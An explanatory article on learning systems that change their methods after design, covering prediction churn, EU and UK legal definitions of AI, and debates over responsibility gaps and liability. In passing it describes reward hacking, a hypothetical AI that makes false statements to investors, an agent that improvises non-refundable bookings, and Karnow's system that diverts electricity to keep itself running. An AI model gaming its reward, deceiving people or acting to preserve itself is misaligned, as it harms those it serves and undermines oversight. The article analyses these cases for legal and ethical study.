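# When learning systems depart from their earlier methods in unforeseen ways: oversight and liability

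## How a learning system comes to work differently than before

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from data and experience, not from rules written by a programmer. Examples include spam filters, chatbots and programs that look for tumours in medical scans. A learning system can change how it does its task, and the new method may be one that nobody designed or expected. Such a change is called a departure. Many departures do no harm, and some are the whole reason for using a learning system. But occasionally one injures somebody or causes them to lose money or a job, which raises the questions of who should answer for it and who should have been watching. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about both, partly because the kind of departure affects who could have foreseen it.

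### The developer sets the goal and training produces the method

For much of the twentieth century, programmers built AI by writing human experts' knowledge as explicit rules. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission of England and Wales, describes such systems as comparatively predictable because people supplied the rules and the same input gave the same output. In machine learning, the developer supplies examples or a way of scoring results, and training produces the rules.

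Software engineers distinguish between a program's specification, which sets out what it must do, and its implementation, which is the exact steps by which it does so. One specification can have many implementations. For example, several procedures for sorting a list of numbers all produce the same sorted list. *All Agents Created Equal?* (Lerch, 2023) applies this distinction to product liability. In ordinary programming a person writes the implementation, whereas in machine learning a person picks a goal, a body of data and a training procedure but does not write the implementation.

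In a neural network, the most common structure in modern machine learning, the method is stored in numbers called weights. No person chooses each weight; training repeatedly adjusts them slightly in whatever direction lowers the measured error. The same network structure can learn many different tasks, so the weights determine whether it reads scans or translates text. Testing can confirm some of what the network does, but Lerch describes the intermediate steps as difficult or impossible to interpret.

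The engineers of Bertha, an experimental self-driving car, coded traffic rules explicitly, as constraints on the parts of the system that had learned from data. In an "end-to-end" design, by contrast, a single model learns steering, lane detection and route planning together, for instance from recordings of a human driver. That program contains no explicit rule for stopping at a red light, so if the car stops, it does so because the drivers in the data stopped.

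Developers check what training has produced by trying the system on examples they held back. Marino and Tamburrini (2006) explain in *Learning robots and human responsibility* that a good score is evidence about future cases only if the held-back examples resemble those cases, and nobody can prove that they do. One branch of learning theory guarantees that, for certain classes of problem, a system will very probably learn a rule that is rarely wrong, but it puts no limit on how bad the rare errors are. (The philosopher Andreas Matthias had concluded from limits like these that sometimes no human justly bears responsibility, a conclusion Marino and Tamburrini reject.) So the developer's knowledge of a learning system's method is incomplete even before the method changes.

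### Four routes to a departure

Some systems keep learning after release. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, with no employee reading them before they go out. The company asks only for persuasive messages, but the system learns from investors' responses that false statements about the company's products bring in more agreements, and it starts to make them.

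**An update by the developer.** Other systems do not learn during use, but people retrain or replace them from time to time. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that uses a tool to rank job applicants. If the personnel department retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, its accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, accuracy may change a lot. Both updates are deliberate, but nobody chose which applicants would rank lower as a result.

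In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and shifts towards whatever scored well. A robot arm can learn to grasp objects this way, and AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players of the board game Go, learned much of its play this way. In one match, AlphaGo used a strategy that nobody had taught it and that expert observers thought unwise until it proved sound later in the game. The same process also produces reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in a way its developers did not intend, for instance by breaking the rules of a game. Both arise from a search guided only by the score the developers wrote, not by what they meant it to reward. Much of this happens in training, before release, which gives the developer a chance to notice it.

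**An agent can come to work differently while its model stays fixed.** An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking many steps itself. The Law Commission gives the example of an agent that plans and books a holiday. Suppose such an agent has always booked rooms on the hotels' own websites. One day a site rejects the payment, so the agent books through a reseller, whose rooms are non-refundable. It saves a note that this worked, and perhaps a short script for doing it again, and starts the next customer's booking from the note. Customers now get a different kind of booking, but the weights of the agent's language model have not changed, so checking only the model's version number would not reveal the difference.

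*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) examines a simpler form of this in systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. It looks only at single questions, and at how the answers change when the collection changes but the weights do not. Measuring such changes over an agent's whole course of action remains an open problem, and this harder case matters most for the holiday booking.

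A system can also change by more than one of these routes at once. For example, a vendor can put a new model into an agent that still has its old notes, and the result may behave like neither the old agent nor anything the vendor tested.

### Departure and drift

Drift, by contrast, is a fall in performance that occurs because the world has changed while the system's method has not. For example, when spammers find new wording, more junk gets through because the filter still applies the patterns it learned two years ago.

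A rough test can distinguish drift from a change in the system in most cases. The tester runs the same inputs through the old and current versions of the system. If the outputs match, the problem is drift, regardless of any change in accuracy. If they differ, something in the system has changed. This requires that somebody kept the old version and, for an agent, its old notes. Because a hosted language model can answer the same question differently on two nominally identical calls, a single comparison proves little. The tester has to run each version several times and check whether outputs differ more between versions than they ordinarily do within one.

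It also fails for an agent that improvises. Faced with the same broken payment page, the old booking agent might well have gone to the reseller too. The world has changed, as it does in drift, but in drift the old method works worse. Here the agent uses a new method, which may work very well by the agent's own measure, so this counts as a departure even before the agent saves anything.

Retraining is the usual remedy for drift, but it is also an update, so it can itself cause a system to depart from its earlier methods. Schnurr describes a hospital case, stylised rather than a recorded incident, in which drift and updates are hard to distinguish. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another, from a different vendor, monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients to limit the number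 of alarms staff receive. The first vendor recalibrates the risk model on a larger and more recent group of patients, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. But its scores are now based on a different population from the one the second vendor used to validate the ward monitor, so the monitor may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

The ward monitor has drifted, because its inputs changed while the monitor itself stayed the same. The hospital's chain of systems as a whole has departed from its earlier method, since the same patient with the same readings may now set off an alarm sooner or later than before. Both descriptions are correct, and which one a person uses depends on what they count as "the system". The vendor of the ward monitor would not find the cause in its own change records.

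### When a better model makes new mistakes

A rise in overall accuracy can hide new errors introduced by an update. Suppose a hospital replaces one diagnostic model with another and compares them on 10,000 patients. The old model errs on 500 cases and the new one on 400, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96%. But the new model corrects 250 of the old errors and makes 150 errors in cases the old model got right.

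| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 9,350 | 150 |
| **Old model wrong** | 250 | 250 |

The update replaced a correct answer with a wrong one for 150 people. The accuracy figure cannot show this because it depends only on the difference between the 250 errors fixed and the 150 introduced. It would be the same if the successor had fixed 100 errors and introduced none, or fixed all 500 and introduced 400.

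Researchers call the 150 cases negative flips. These are one form of prediction churn, in which individual predictions change when a developer retrains or replaces a model, even if average performance stays the same. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied negative flips in image classifiers at Amazon and measured them as a share of all cases, which here is 1.5%.

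Their work also gives a way to check whether the invented hospital is realistic. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the new model would fail on 4% of the 9,500 cases that the old model got right, which is 380. In the example it fails on 150 of them, about 39% of that number. When Yan and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice on a standard image collection, the figure was about 30%. The hospital's result is therefore somewhat worse than theirs, but still plausible.

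Retraining can change how a system works because training stops at one of many settings of the weights that do about equally well overall, and which one it reaches depends partly on chance. Those settings have similar error rates but produce errors on different cases. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of a large classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each copy is right on half of those images, replacing one with the other introduces new errors, called negative flips, on 5.2% of the test images with no gain in accuracy. Replacing an early network, AlexNet, with a far more accurate one still produced negative flips on 3% of images.

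At least for image classifiers, a developer who measures negative flips can remove well over half of them with little increase in overall error. Yan and colleagues added a training penalty that pulls the new model's outputs towards the old model's, with extra weight on cases the old model got right. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's overall error rose from 30.29% to 30.47%.

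Language models behave similarly. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of several openly available models. They selected some examples from an update to Qwen, a Chinese family of models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old version answered "blue whale", which the benchmark counts as correct, and the new one answered "howler monkey". In a school arithmetic problem, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. The old version gave the correct total, $7,425. The new one gave $2,925, the total for a week with only one weekday.

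Those cases were hand-picked, but counts also show new versions failing at tasks the old ones could do. On one set of short programming tasks, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 problems, depending on the pair of versions, and the new ones failed on 10 to 17 of these. That is at least 8%, several times the rate in the hospital example. The models were small by current standards and the tasks were few, so the exact percentage is a poor guide to the largest commercial systems.

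A system's behavior can also change while its model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that look up documents, and counts the individual queries whose results get worse when a developer replaces only the search component.

None of this identifies the 150 patients in advance, though partial methods exist. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that, on chemistry data, disagreement between a model and a second one trained on a resampled version of the data is a better guide to which predictions are likely to flip than the first model's own uncertainty. This gives the developer a list of doubtful cases but doesn't show which ones will go wrong.

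### Two legal descriptions of AI

Lawmakers and lawyers have had to decide whether to include the capacity to change when they describe AI, and the European Union included it. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, the Union's general regulation on AI, covers machine-based systems that have some degree of autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. It adds that such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". An amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 changed other parts of Article 3 but not this definition, according to the text reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page.

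The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so that the same input can give a different result. They also explain that a system without this capacity can still be an AI system, because the definition says only that a system "may" be adaptive. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on how to interpret the definition.

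Of the four routes, learning in use is the clearest case of adaptiveness. An agent that stores notes plausibly fits too, since the Commission explains adaptiveness in terms of behaviour, not weights. Trial and error before release does not fit, because it ends before deployment. An ordinary update does not fit either, because the developer makes the change from outside. The Act has separate rules for modified systems.

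On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a statement on how existing English private law applies to harm from AI, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The Taskforce is a group of legal and technical experts led by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the country's senior civil judge, and backed by the Ministry of Justice. Its statement, which is guidance and not legislation, defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of the draft, "autonomous" means able to generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. The Taskforce describes this autonomy as an unpredictable relation between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited control by the user.

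The Taskforce considered adaptability but left it out of its definition. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, a law firm's account of the draft, reports that the Taskforce did so because any legal issue that adaptability raises would already arise from autonomy. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) confirms that the final version kept this definition.

That reasoning is hard to fault when a person sues over a single harmful output. A patient with a wrong diagnosis faces the same difficulty whether the model acquired the faulty pattern last week or three years ago, because nobody wrote the pattern down and nobody can easily explain it. The reasoning is weaker if the system has changed since its developer tested it, because the test results then describe a different system from the one that did the harm. A court can still ask the ordinary question of whether the developer took reasonable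 care, so the Taskforce may still be right that no separate principle is necessary. (Its own statement does give one kind of change some legal weight, since a developer who releases safety updates may thereby take on a duty of care, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes.) Change is harder to handle for a regulator who approves a system once, before it goes on sale, because the approval applies only to that version. The AI Act relies on this kind of assessment for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if the law did not mention change.

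### Negligence, strict liability and foreseeability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In English law, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell short of the required standard, that this failure caused the loss, and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. A developer that causes harm is therefore not liable in negligence if it was as careful as a reasonable developer would have been.

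Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is strictly liable for death, personal injury or damage to private property caused by a defective product, however careful the producer was. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In England, the Act generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product such as a robot. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that AI supplied purely as software is unlikely to count as "goods" under the Act, and that the Law Commission intends to review the point.

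In negligence law, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have expected harm of that kind, even without foreseeing the exact mechanism. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that passes an enormous number of tests without hurting anyone and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The makers might argue that they could not have foreseen the injury. But even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and a robot that moves around the same rooms as a baby might hurt the baby for one reason or another. The makers could still escape liability by showing that they took every reasonable precaution.

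Much the same analysis applies to the hospital's new diagnostic model. Its developer can foresee that the model will give some patients a wrong answer where the old one would have given a correct one, because nearly every update has that effect, but it cannot identify those patients in advance. That is probably enough under the Law Commission's account of foreseeability, so the developer's case depends on whether releasing the model was reasonable, given whatever checks it ran first.

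## The view that no human can justly be held responsible

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn during use will cause harms for which no one can justly be held responsible, because no one had enough knowledge or control. He called this a responsibility gap. He thought that justice requires more than negligence law, which does not require a developer to have foreseen exactly how a harm would occur. Much of the later debate consists of replies to his paper.

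### The argument and its four cases

Matthias explains that the operating manual of an ordinary machine divides responsibility between maker and operator. The maker states how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it accepts responsibility for the results. For simple objects, common knowledge takes the place of the manual. Someone who burns down their house with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

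In some accidents nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody deserves blame for this and that society bears the cost.

A learning machine upsets the arrangement because no manual can list everything it will do. The argument has five steps:

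1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. Control requires knowing the particular facts and being free to choose among alternative actions.
2. A machine that learns during use takes its behaviour partly from the people and situations it meets. The programmer therefore hands some control to the machine's surroundings and can neither predict nor fully check the result.
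3. Often nobody can supervise the machine closely enough to make up for this.
4. So some harms occur that no programmer, manufacturer or operator controlled, and it would be unjust to hold any of them responsible.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

For the second step, Matthias relies on a history of programming. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect every instruction, so every error is the programmer's. With a neural network, the programmer can only run tests and watch the output. If the network also learns by trial and error while in use, its behaviour keeps changing after the tests, and some errors are part of how it learns. In genetic programming, which produces programs by simulated evolution, the programmer does not write the final program.

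Supervision fails for several reasons. A flight control system may have radar data its operator lacks, and a controller for 16 lifts in a 90-floor building makes decisions too quickly for a person to follow. An agent may also act where its maker cannot see it, so people discover a fault much later.

Matthias's first case is another vehicle on Mars, but this one learns. It films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. Like the earlier vehicle, it falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing.

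The next machine is an adaptive lift, which learns traffic patterns to shorten waits and was already common in tall office buildings in 2004. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift's average performance will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this wait.

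A third system looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, for use in places without a senior pathologist. Its makers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely, so some healthy patients receive a frightening diagnosis. Matthias also imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that could learn new ways of walking. It learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and it injures a child while galloping around a flat.

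Makers can measure how reliable their machines are, but Matthias argues in a footnote that this does not help to decide who is responsible for an error. Even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, he writes, that is no guarantee against an error.

### How much knowledge is enough?

The cancer program fits the argument badly because the case does not depend on learning after release, and the makers knew there would be false alarms because they chose that balance of errors. Matthias treats these errors as a risk that society accepts for the benefits. He may be right, but then the makers escape blame because their choice was reasonable, not because they lacked control over it.

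The robot dog supports this view much better, because it changes its method after sale in a way nobody specified. Still, as with the Law Commission's household robot, injury to a child is a foreseeable kind of harm, and the maker chose to let the machine experiment with its gait.

The footnote about statistics matters because, if knowing the rate of errors counts as knowledge, the makers in most of these cases had it, and the first step of the argument no longer excuses them. But Matthias requires knowledge of the particular facts, so he would not consider it enough that the developer of the hospital's new diagnostic model knew its rate of new errors.

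Yet people are often held responsible for risks even when they could not have known who would be harmed. A driver who speeds past a school does not know which child, if any, will step into the road. Matthias could respond that the driver is careless, whereas the makers he describes did everything they could. That distinction seems fair, but it limits his argument to careful makers, whom negligence law would not hold liable either.

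Matthias also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual does not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but by his own account of manuals it comes close to closing the responsibility gap. A manufacturer that gave no warning is responsible for that omission, and a building owner who installs the lift despite a warning that it occasionally strands people has accepted the risk. Matthias would have to reply that a vague warning gives the owner no real control, which again depends on how specific a person's knowledge must be.

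### Blame and compensation

Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. Marino and Tamburrini think this is a mistake. They accept that makers cannot predict exactly what a learning robot will do and that moral blame requires control, but they deny that every kind of responsibility requires it. The law has long made parents, pet owners and factory owners pay for damage they did not directly cause. Producers of goods pay under an old principle, *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, which holds that whoever takes the benefits should also bear the burdens. On this approach, society has to decide which kinds of damage it can tolerate and who should pay for them.

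Parents are the weaker precedent because, as Marino and Tamburrini describe it, they pay when they have failed to educate or supervise their children properly, which is still a kind of fault. The producer pays because it profits, and European Union product liability law rests on a similar idea. Matthias had little reason to reject this basis for liability, since he mentions taxation and insurance as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Marino and Tamburrini conclude that there are no responsibility gaps at all, but their reply does not refute his claim about blame.

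*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a responsibility gap from a liability gap. A responsibility gap exists when people helped to cause a harm but lacked the kind of control that would make them deserve moral blame. A liability gap is the risk that victims will bear their own losses. Either can occur alone. If Sony paid for the child's injury under a strict liability rule, the child would be compensated even if nobody was to blame. A reckless developer who went bankrupt would be to blame, but the victim might still get nothing.

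### Whether courts would excuse the developer

Some lawyers have argued that learning systems create a liability gap too. Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, imagines an air traffic control system called Alef, made up of many programs by different authors that run on aircraft, in control towers and on satellites. Programs constantly join and leave, and some write new ones. Alef might detect that collision warnings sound long before a collision is close, and start to route aircraft nearer to obstacles than it should.

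Karnow thinks American courts should then excuse the people who built Alef. Its specific misjudgments are not reasonably foreseeable, so courts should treat them as a superseding cause, a later event, such as an unexpected storm, that relieves an earlier actor of liability. Karnow also cites a Californian case in which McDonald's was not liable for deaths in a mass shooting at one of its restaurants, because the attack was unforeseeable.

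Many events contribute to any accident, and courts use the doctrine of proximate cause to pick out those that count in law. He also argues that in Alef, so many short-lived programs act on each other at once that a court would have nothing stable to pick out.

Engineers could give Alef a fixed rule never to let two aircraft come within a certain distance. Karnow replies that people learn which rules they need only after something goes wrong, and that adding enough rules would destroy the flexibility that made Alef useful.

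The foreseeability argument is weaker than it looks because, as Karnow himself says, the test concerns the type of harm, and a collision is surely the first type anyone would expect from faulty air traffic control. A better example of unforeseeable harm is one he mentions in passing, in which Alef diverts electricity from nearby homes to keep itself running. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) reports that other commentators draw a similar distinction, accepting that behaviour arising from the interaction of a system's parts may cause unforeseeable categories of harm. Such cases would fall outside the ordinary rule, but they are much rarer than unexpected behaviour in general.

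Systems that don't learn can also behave in unforeseen ways. Karnow describes a disk controller that worked well in most circumstances but sometimes corrupted data when users combined it with new operating systems such as IBM's OS/2 Warp. He thinks no reasonable person would have predicted this, so neither manufacturer should be liable. In a later chapter, *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), he still thought negligence and strict liability were probably insufficient for autonomous robots, although he did not count the drones of that time as autonomous.

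Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, applies the idea of a superseding cause to learning. One of his examples of an unexpected solution is C-Path, a program that studied breast cancer samples. It found that the supportive tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prognosis better than the cancer cells did, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. When a system also learns after release, even the most careful designer cannot control its later experience. A court could therefore treat that experience as a superseding cause, which might leave victims without compensation.

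Scherer offers this as a warning and points out that the designers wanted the system to find unexpected solutions. He proposes regulating AI indirectly through differences in liability.

The prospect is more troubling because, under the definition he quotes from an authoritative summary of American tort law, a superseding cause protects someone "whose tortious conduct was a factual cause of harm". In a negligence case, a careful developer does not need that protection because it has done nothing wrong. A court that treated learning as a superseding cause would therefore mainly excuse careless developers. Matthias's appeal to justice does not support that, since he was concerned with people who could not have done better.

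### When someone must answer for a death

Compensation may be irrelevant in war. In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, with no malfunction and no mistake about the target. He asks who should be tried for the war crime.

Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible if they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, because whoever then sent it into battle took on that risk. They are also not responsible if the weapon has learned so much from experience that its choices are no longer theirs. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. Holding the commanding officer responsible becomes unfair as the weapon makes more of its own choices. Putting the machine on trial would be pointless, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished.

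Sparrow believes that fighting justly requires someone to answer for every death, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who it is. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Danaher (2017) quotes the passage in which Sparrow concludes this as the classic statement of the argument. Matthias starts from much the same gap but reaches the opposite conclusion, since he assumes that society will keep the machines. Sparrow says that having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but that the speed of combat and weak communication links will push armies to drop that approval.

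Sparrow makes a concession that matters for most learning systems. He writes that a weapon may be close enough to long-range artillery if it is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can always predict what it will do. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss, and remains responsible when they do. Sparrow's responsibility gap arises only if a machine really chooses its own targets, and he suspects that even very advanced machines would fall into a grey area between mechanism and moral agent. A lift that learns traffic patterns, or a booking agent that tries a new reseller, is unpredictable in the way artillery is, so by Sparrow's reasoning the people who put it into use would still be responsible.

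### Four gaps where Matthias saw one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that "responsibility" covers several things, which AI can undermine separately.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for wrongdoing | A road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to another person | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
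| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A government that relies on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to carry it out | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits |

Matthias's argument concerns only culpability, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that learning machines did not create the culpability gap. Large organisations already produce it, because so many people contribute to a decision that each has an excuse. AI adds contributors. Those involved in an automated car's crash may include the driver, the car maker, two software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers. The more easily all of them can avoid blame, the less reason they have to prevent crashes. Victims are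 also less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

The distinctions help with departures that injure nobody. When the retailer updates its tool for ranking job applicants, an applicant who drops down the list may have lost nothing that a court would compensate, and perhaps nobody was careless. But the applicant could reasonably expect an explanation, and the personnel department may be unable to give one. The retailer can address this, for example by refusing to use a tool whose rankings it cannot explain, so it is misleading here for Matthias to call the gap inevitable.

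Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow fatalists, but they also criticise writers who dismiss the problem or expect a single technical or legal fix. They instead propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the technology and the organisation around it so that both respond to human reasons and suit human abilities.

### Does a gap exist, and would it matter?

*Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) describes several philosophers who think the worry is misplaced. Daniel Tigard argues that there is no moral responsibility gap because the ways people hold each other responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. Sebastian Köhler compares using autonomous machines to using trained dogs and regards the hardest cases as accidents. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) asks whether anger at an AI system makes any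 more sense than anger at a car for breaking down. It concludes that a detached attitude to AI is appropriate and that AI systems do not undermine the practice of holding people responsible.

Peter Königs, by contrast, holds that responsibility gaps may arise but that people need not worry much about them. According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Königs thinks a gap can plausibly arise only when a harm involved no carelessness or malice. A careless engineer is still blameworthy, however unpredictable the machine was. This also answers much of the worry about incentives, since developers who want to avoid blame still have to be careful.

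Champagne replies that Königs contradicts himself. He argues that responsibility is good and a gap is the lack of it, so a responsibility gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is. Champagne also objects that nobody can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous robot does, so it makes no sense to demand more care from its engineers.

The argument from definitions is not convincing. When lightning kills a walker, the death is terrible, but the lack of a culprit does not make it worse. Champagne's other objection applies only to machines whose decisions have no causal link to their makers, and he says at the start of his paper that nobody has yet built robots that can make their own decisions. Yet he later uses Matthias's lift as a real example. The lift's behaviour depends heavily on its maker, who decided what it should minimise and what it could sense.

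Königs's position has a different weakness because it needs a clear standard of care. When nobody knows how a system's method will change, engineers may disagree about how much testing is enough, and a developer can then plausibly claim that it was careful.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke want to close the gap by making users responsible. In their view, only those who can respect other people's rights may act freely in society, and machines cannot do this. A machine therefore acts on a freedom borrowed from its user, who is responsible from the start for whatever it does. They reject as scapegoating a rival proposal in which a senior figure, such as a general, accepts blame in advance.

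Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's own proposal, to hold users responsible, invites much the same complaint. A customer who asks an agent to book a holiday knows far less about the agent than its developer does and cannot see the agent's notes. The two writers expect their proposal to lead companies indirectly to make safer machines, but this would require users to be able to tell which machines are safe.

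### A fund that pays without proof of fault

Even if no one can justly be blamed, victims still need compensation. Karnow proposed an insurance fund called the Turing Registry. A developer would submit a program, and the Registry would estimate its risk and charge a premium that rose with the program's intelligence and range of action. It would then add an encrypted certificate. Airlines, hotels and other sites would admit only certified programs. If a certified program was involved in some harm, the Registry would pay without inquiring into fault or proximate cause. Karnow argues that ordinary liability insurance could not do this because it pays only after someone has shown that the insured person is liable.

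Karnow recognises that the Registry might not cover people outside the network, such as neighbours who lose their electricity when Alef diverts it, and that it would have to assess programs whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail. He answers the second difficulty by arguing that the Registry needs only the probability of dangerous behaviour, much as a life insurer needs only the probability of death. Matthias set aside this kind of statistical knowledge, which may not show who deserves blame but can be enough to set a premium.

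The hardest problem for the fund is that programs that rewrite and copy themselves may soon bear little resemblance to what the Registry examined for certification. Karnow suggests attaching the certificate to the messages that programs exchange, so that a site can recognise a certified program however much its code has changed. The certificate would show where a message came from, but not whether the program is still as safe as when it was certified.

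Suppose the Registry covers 10,000 copies of a holiday-booking agent and expects 20 claims a year, averaging £500 each. It needs £10,000 a year, or £1 per copy, before its own costs. Then the agents learn to book non-refundable rooms, and claims rise to 400 a year. The Registry now needs £20 per copy but has collected only £1.

Insurance also works best when losses are independent, because then many customers' premiums cover a few customers' accidents. Copies of one agent may all change together, for instance if they share notes or receive the same update. A fund could adjust its premiums often and keep large reserves, but then it would have to monitor the agents closely.

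Critics also object that compensation does not satisfy the wish to blame someone. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke report this complaint against arrangements in which a person agrees in advance to answer for a machine, and it applies to a compensation fund as well. The complaint hardly matters when the harm is a ruined holiday, but it would matter a great deal to the relatives of the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example.

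### Making the system a legal person

The law could instead make the system itself liable. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then be responsible for the damage they cause. No jurisdiction seems to have done this. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that the law treats AI systems as objects, not persons, everywhere it has ruled on the question.

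Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. Human beings are natural persons, whose rights rest on facts about their nature. Companies are fictional persons, which the law creates to organise relations between people. A proposal to make AI liable for damage need not treat it like a human being, since a company can own property and pay damages without being conscious. Alexander and colleagues expect that it will become harder to treat AI as an object in future, for example if people want to marry robot companions or leave them money. But they think today's difficult liability cases may be manageable without changing AI's legal category.

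Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes using company law to give AI systems limited legal personality. Each system would act through an operating company with a fixed purpose, under a holding company controlled by humans. Brensing, who runs an organisation called the AGI Rights Project, says a pilot with limited companies in the European Union is under development. He cites Hadfield and Koh (2025), who point out that an AI agent that people could sue would need its own assets for a court to seize.

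The practical objection is that the operating company may have too few assets to compensate a victim. If it owns €100,000 and its system causes an injury worth €2 million, the victim can recover only 5% from it. Brensing would make the holding company ultimately liable. But then the people behind the holding company would pay for harm they may not have controlled, which is what Marino and Tamburrini recommended without creating a new kind of person. Without the holding company's liability, people could use the operating company to avoid paying. Brensing acknowledges that Lynn LoPucki made this objection in 2017, warning that companies run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes.

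Giving an AI system legal personality is even less useful for assigning blame. If Sparrow is right that punishment requires suffering, fining an AI system's company punishes only the humans who own it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list electronic personhood among the remedies that risk "legal solutionism", because a new liability rule does not by itself change how people design and use AI.

The strongest argument for giving an AI legal personality concerns what Leibo and colleagues (2025, also cited by Brensing) call an "orphan" AI, one that keeps running after its owner has disappeared. Anyone it harms then has nobody else to sue. But a victim who sues the AI can recover only what somebody set aside beforehand, and the law could require owners to provide a deposit or insurance without making the AI a legal person.

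## The view that developers answer for the unpredictability they choose

Some lawyers reply to Matthias that the makers of learning machines choose the machines' unpredictability, which he treated as a fact they could not change. A company that sells a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict usually does so because the system works better or costs less, and these lawyers think the company should not be able to use that choice as an excuse. On this view, ordinary negligence law can deal with departures as long as courts ask whether that general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have foreseen the exact chain of events.

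### The kind of harm and the chain of events

The House of Lords drew this distinction in 1963 in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case. Post Office workers had left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the vapour exploded, and he was severely burned. The judges held the Post Office liable because it could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though it could not have foreseen the explosion.

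American courts reason similarly when they decide whether a defendant was careless. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally careless because they expose other people to the same dangers, although the second driver owes far more in damages.

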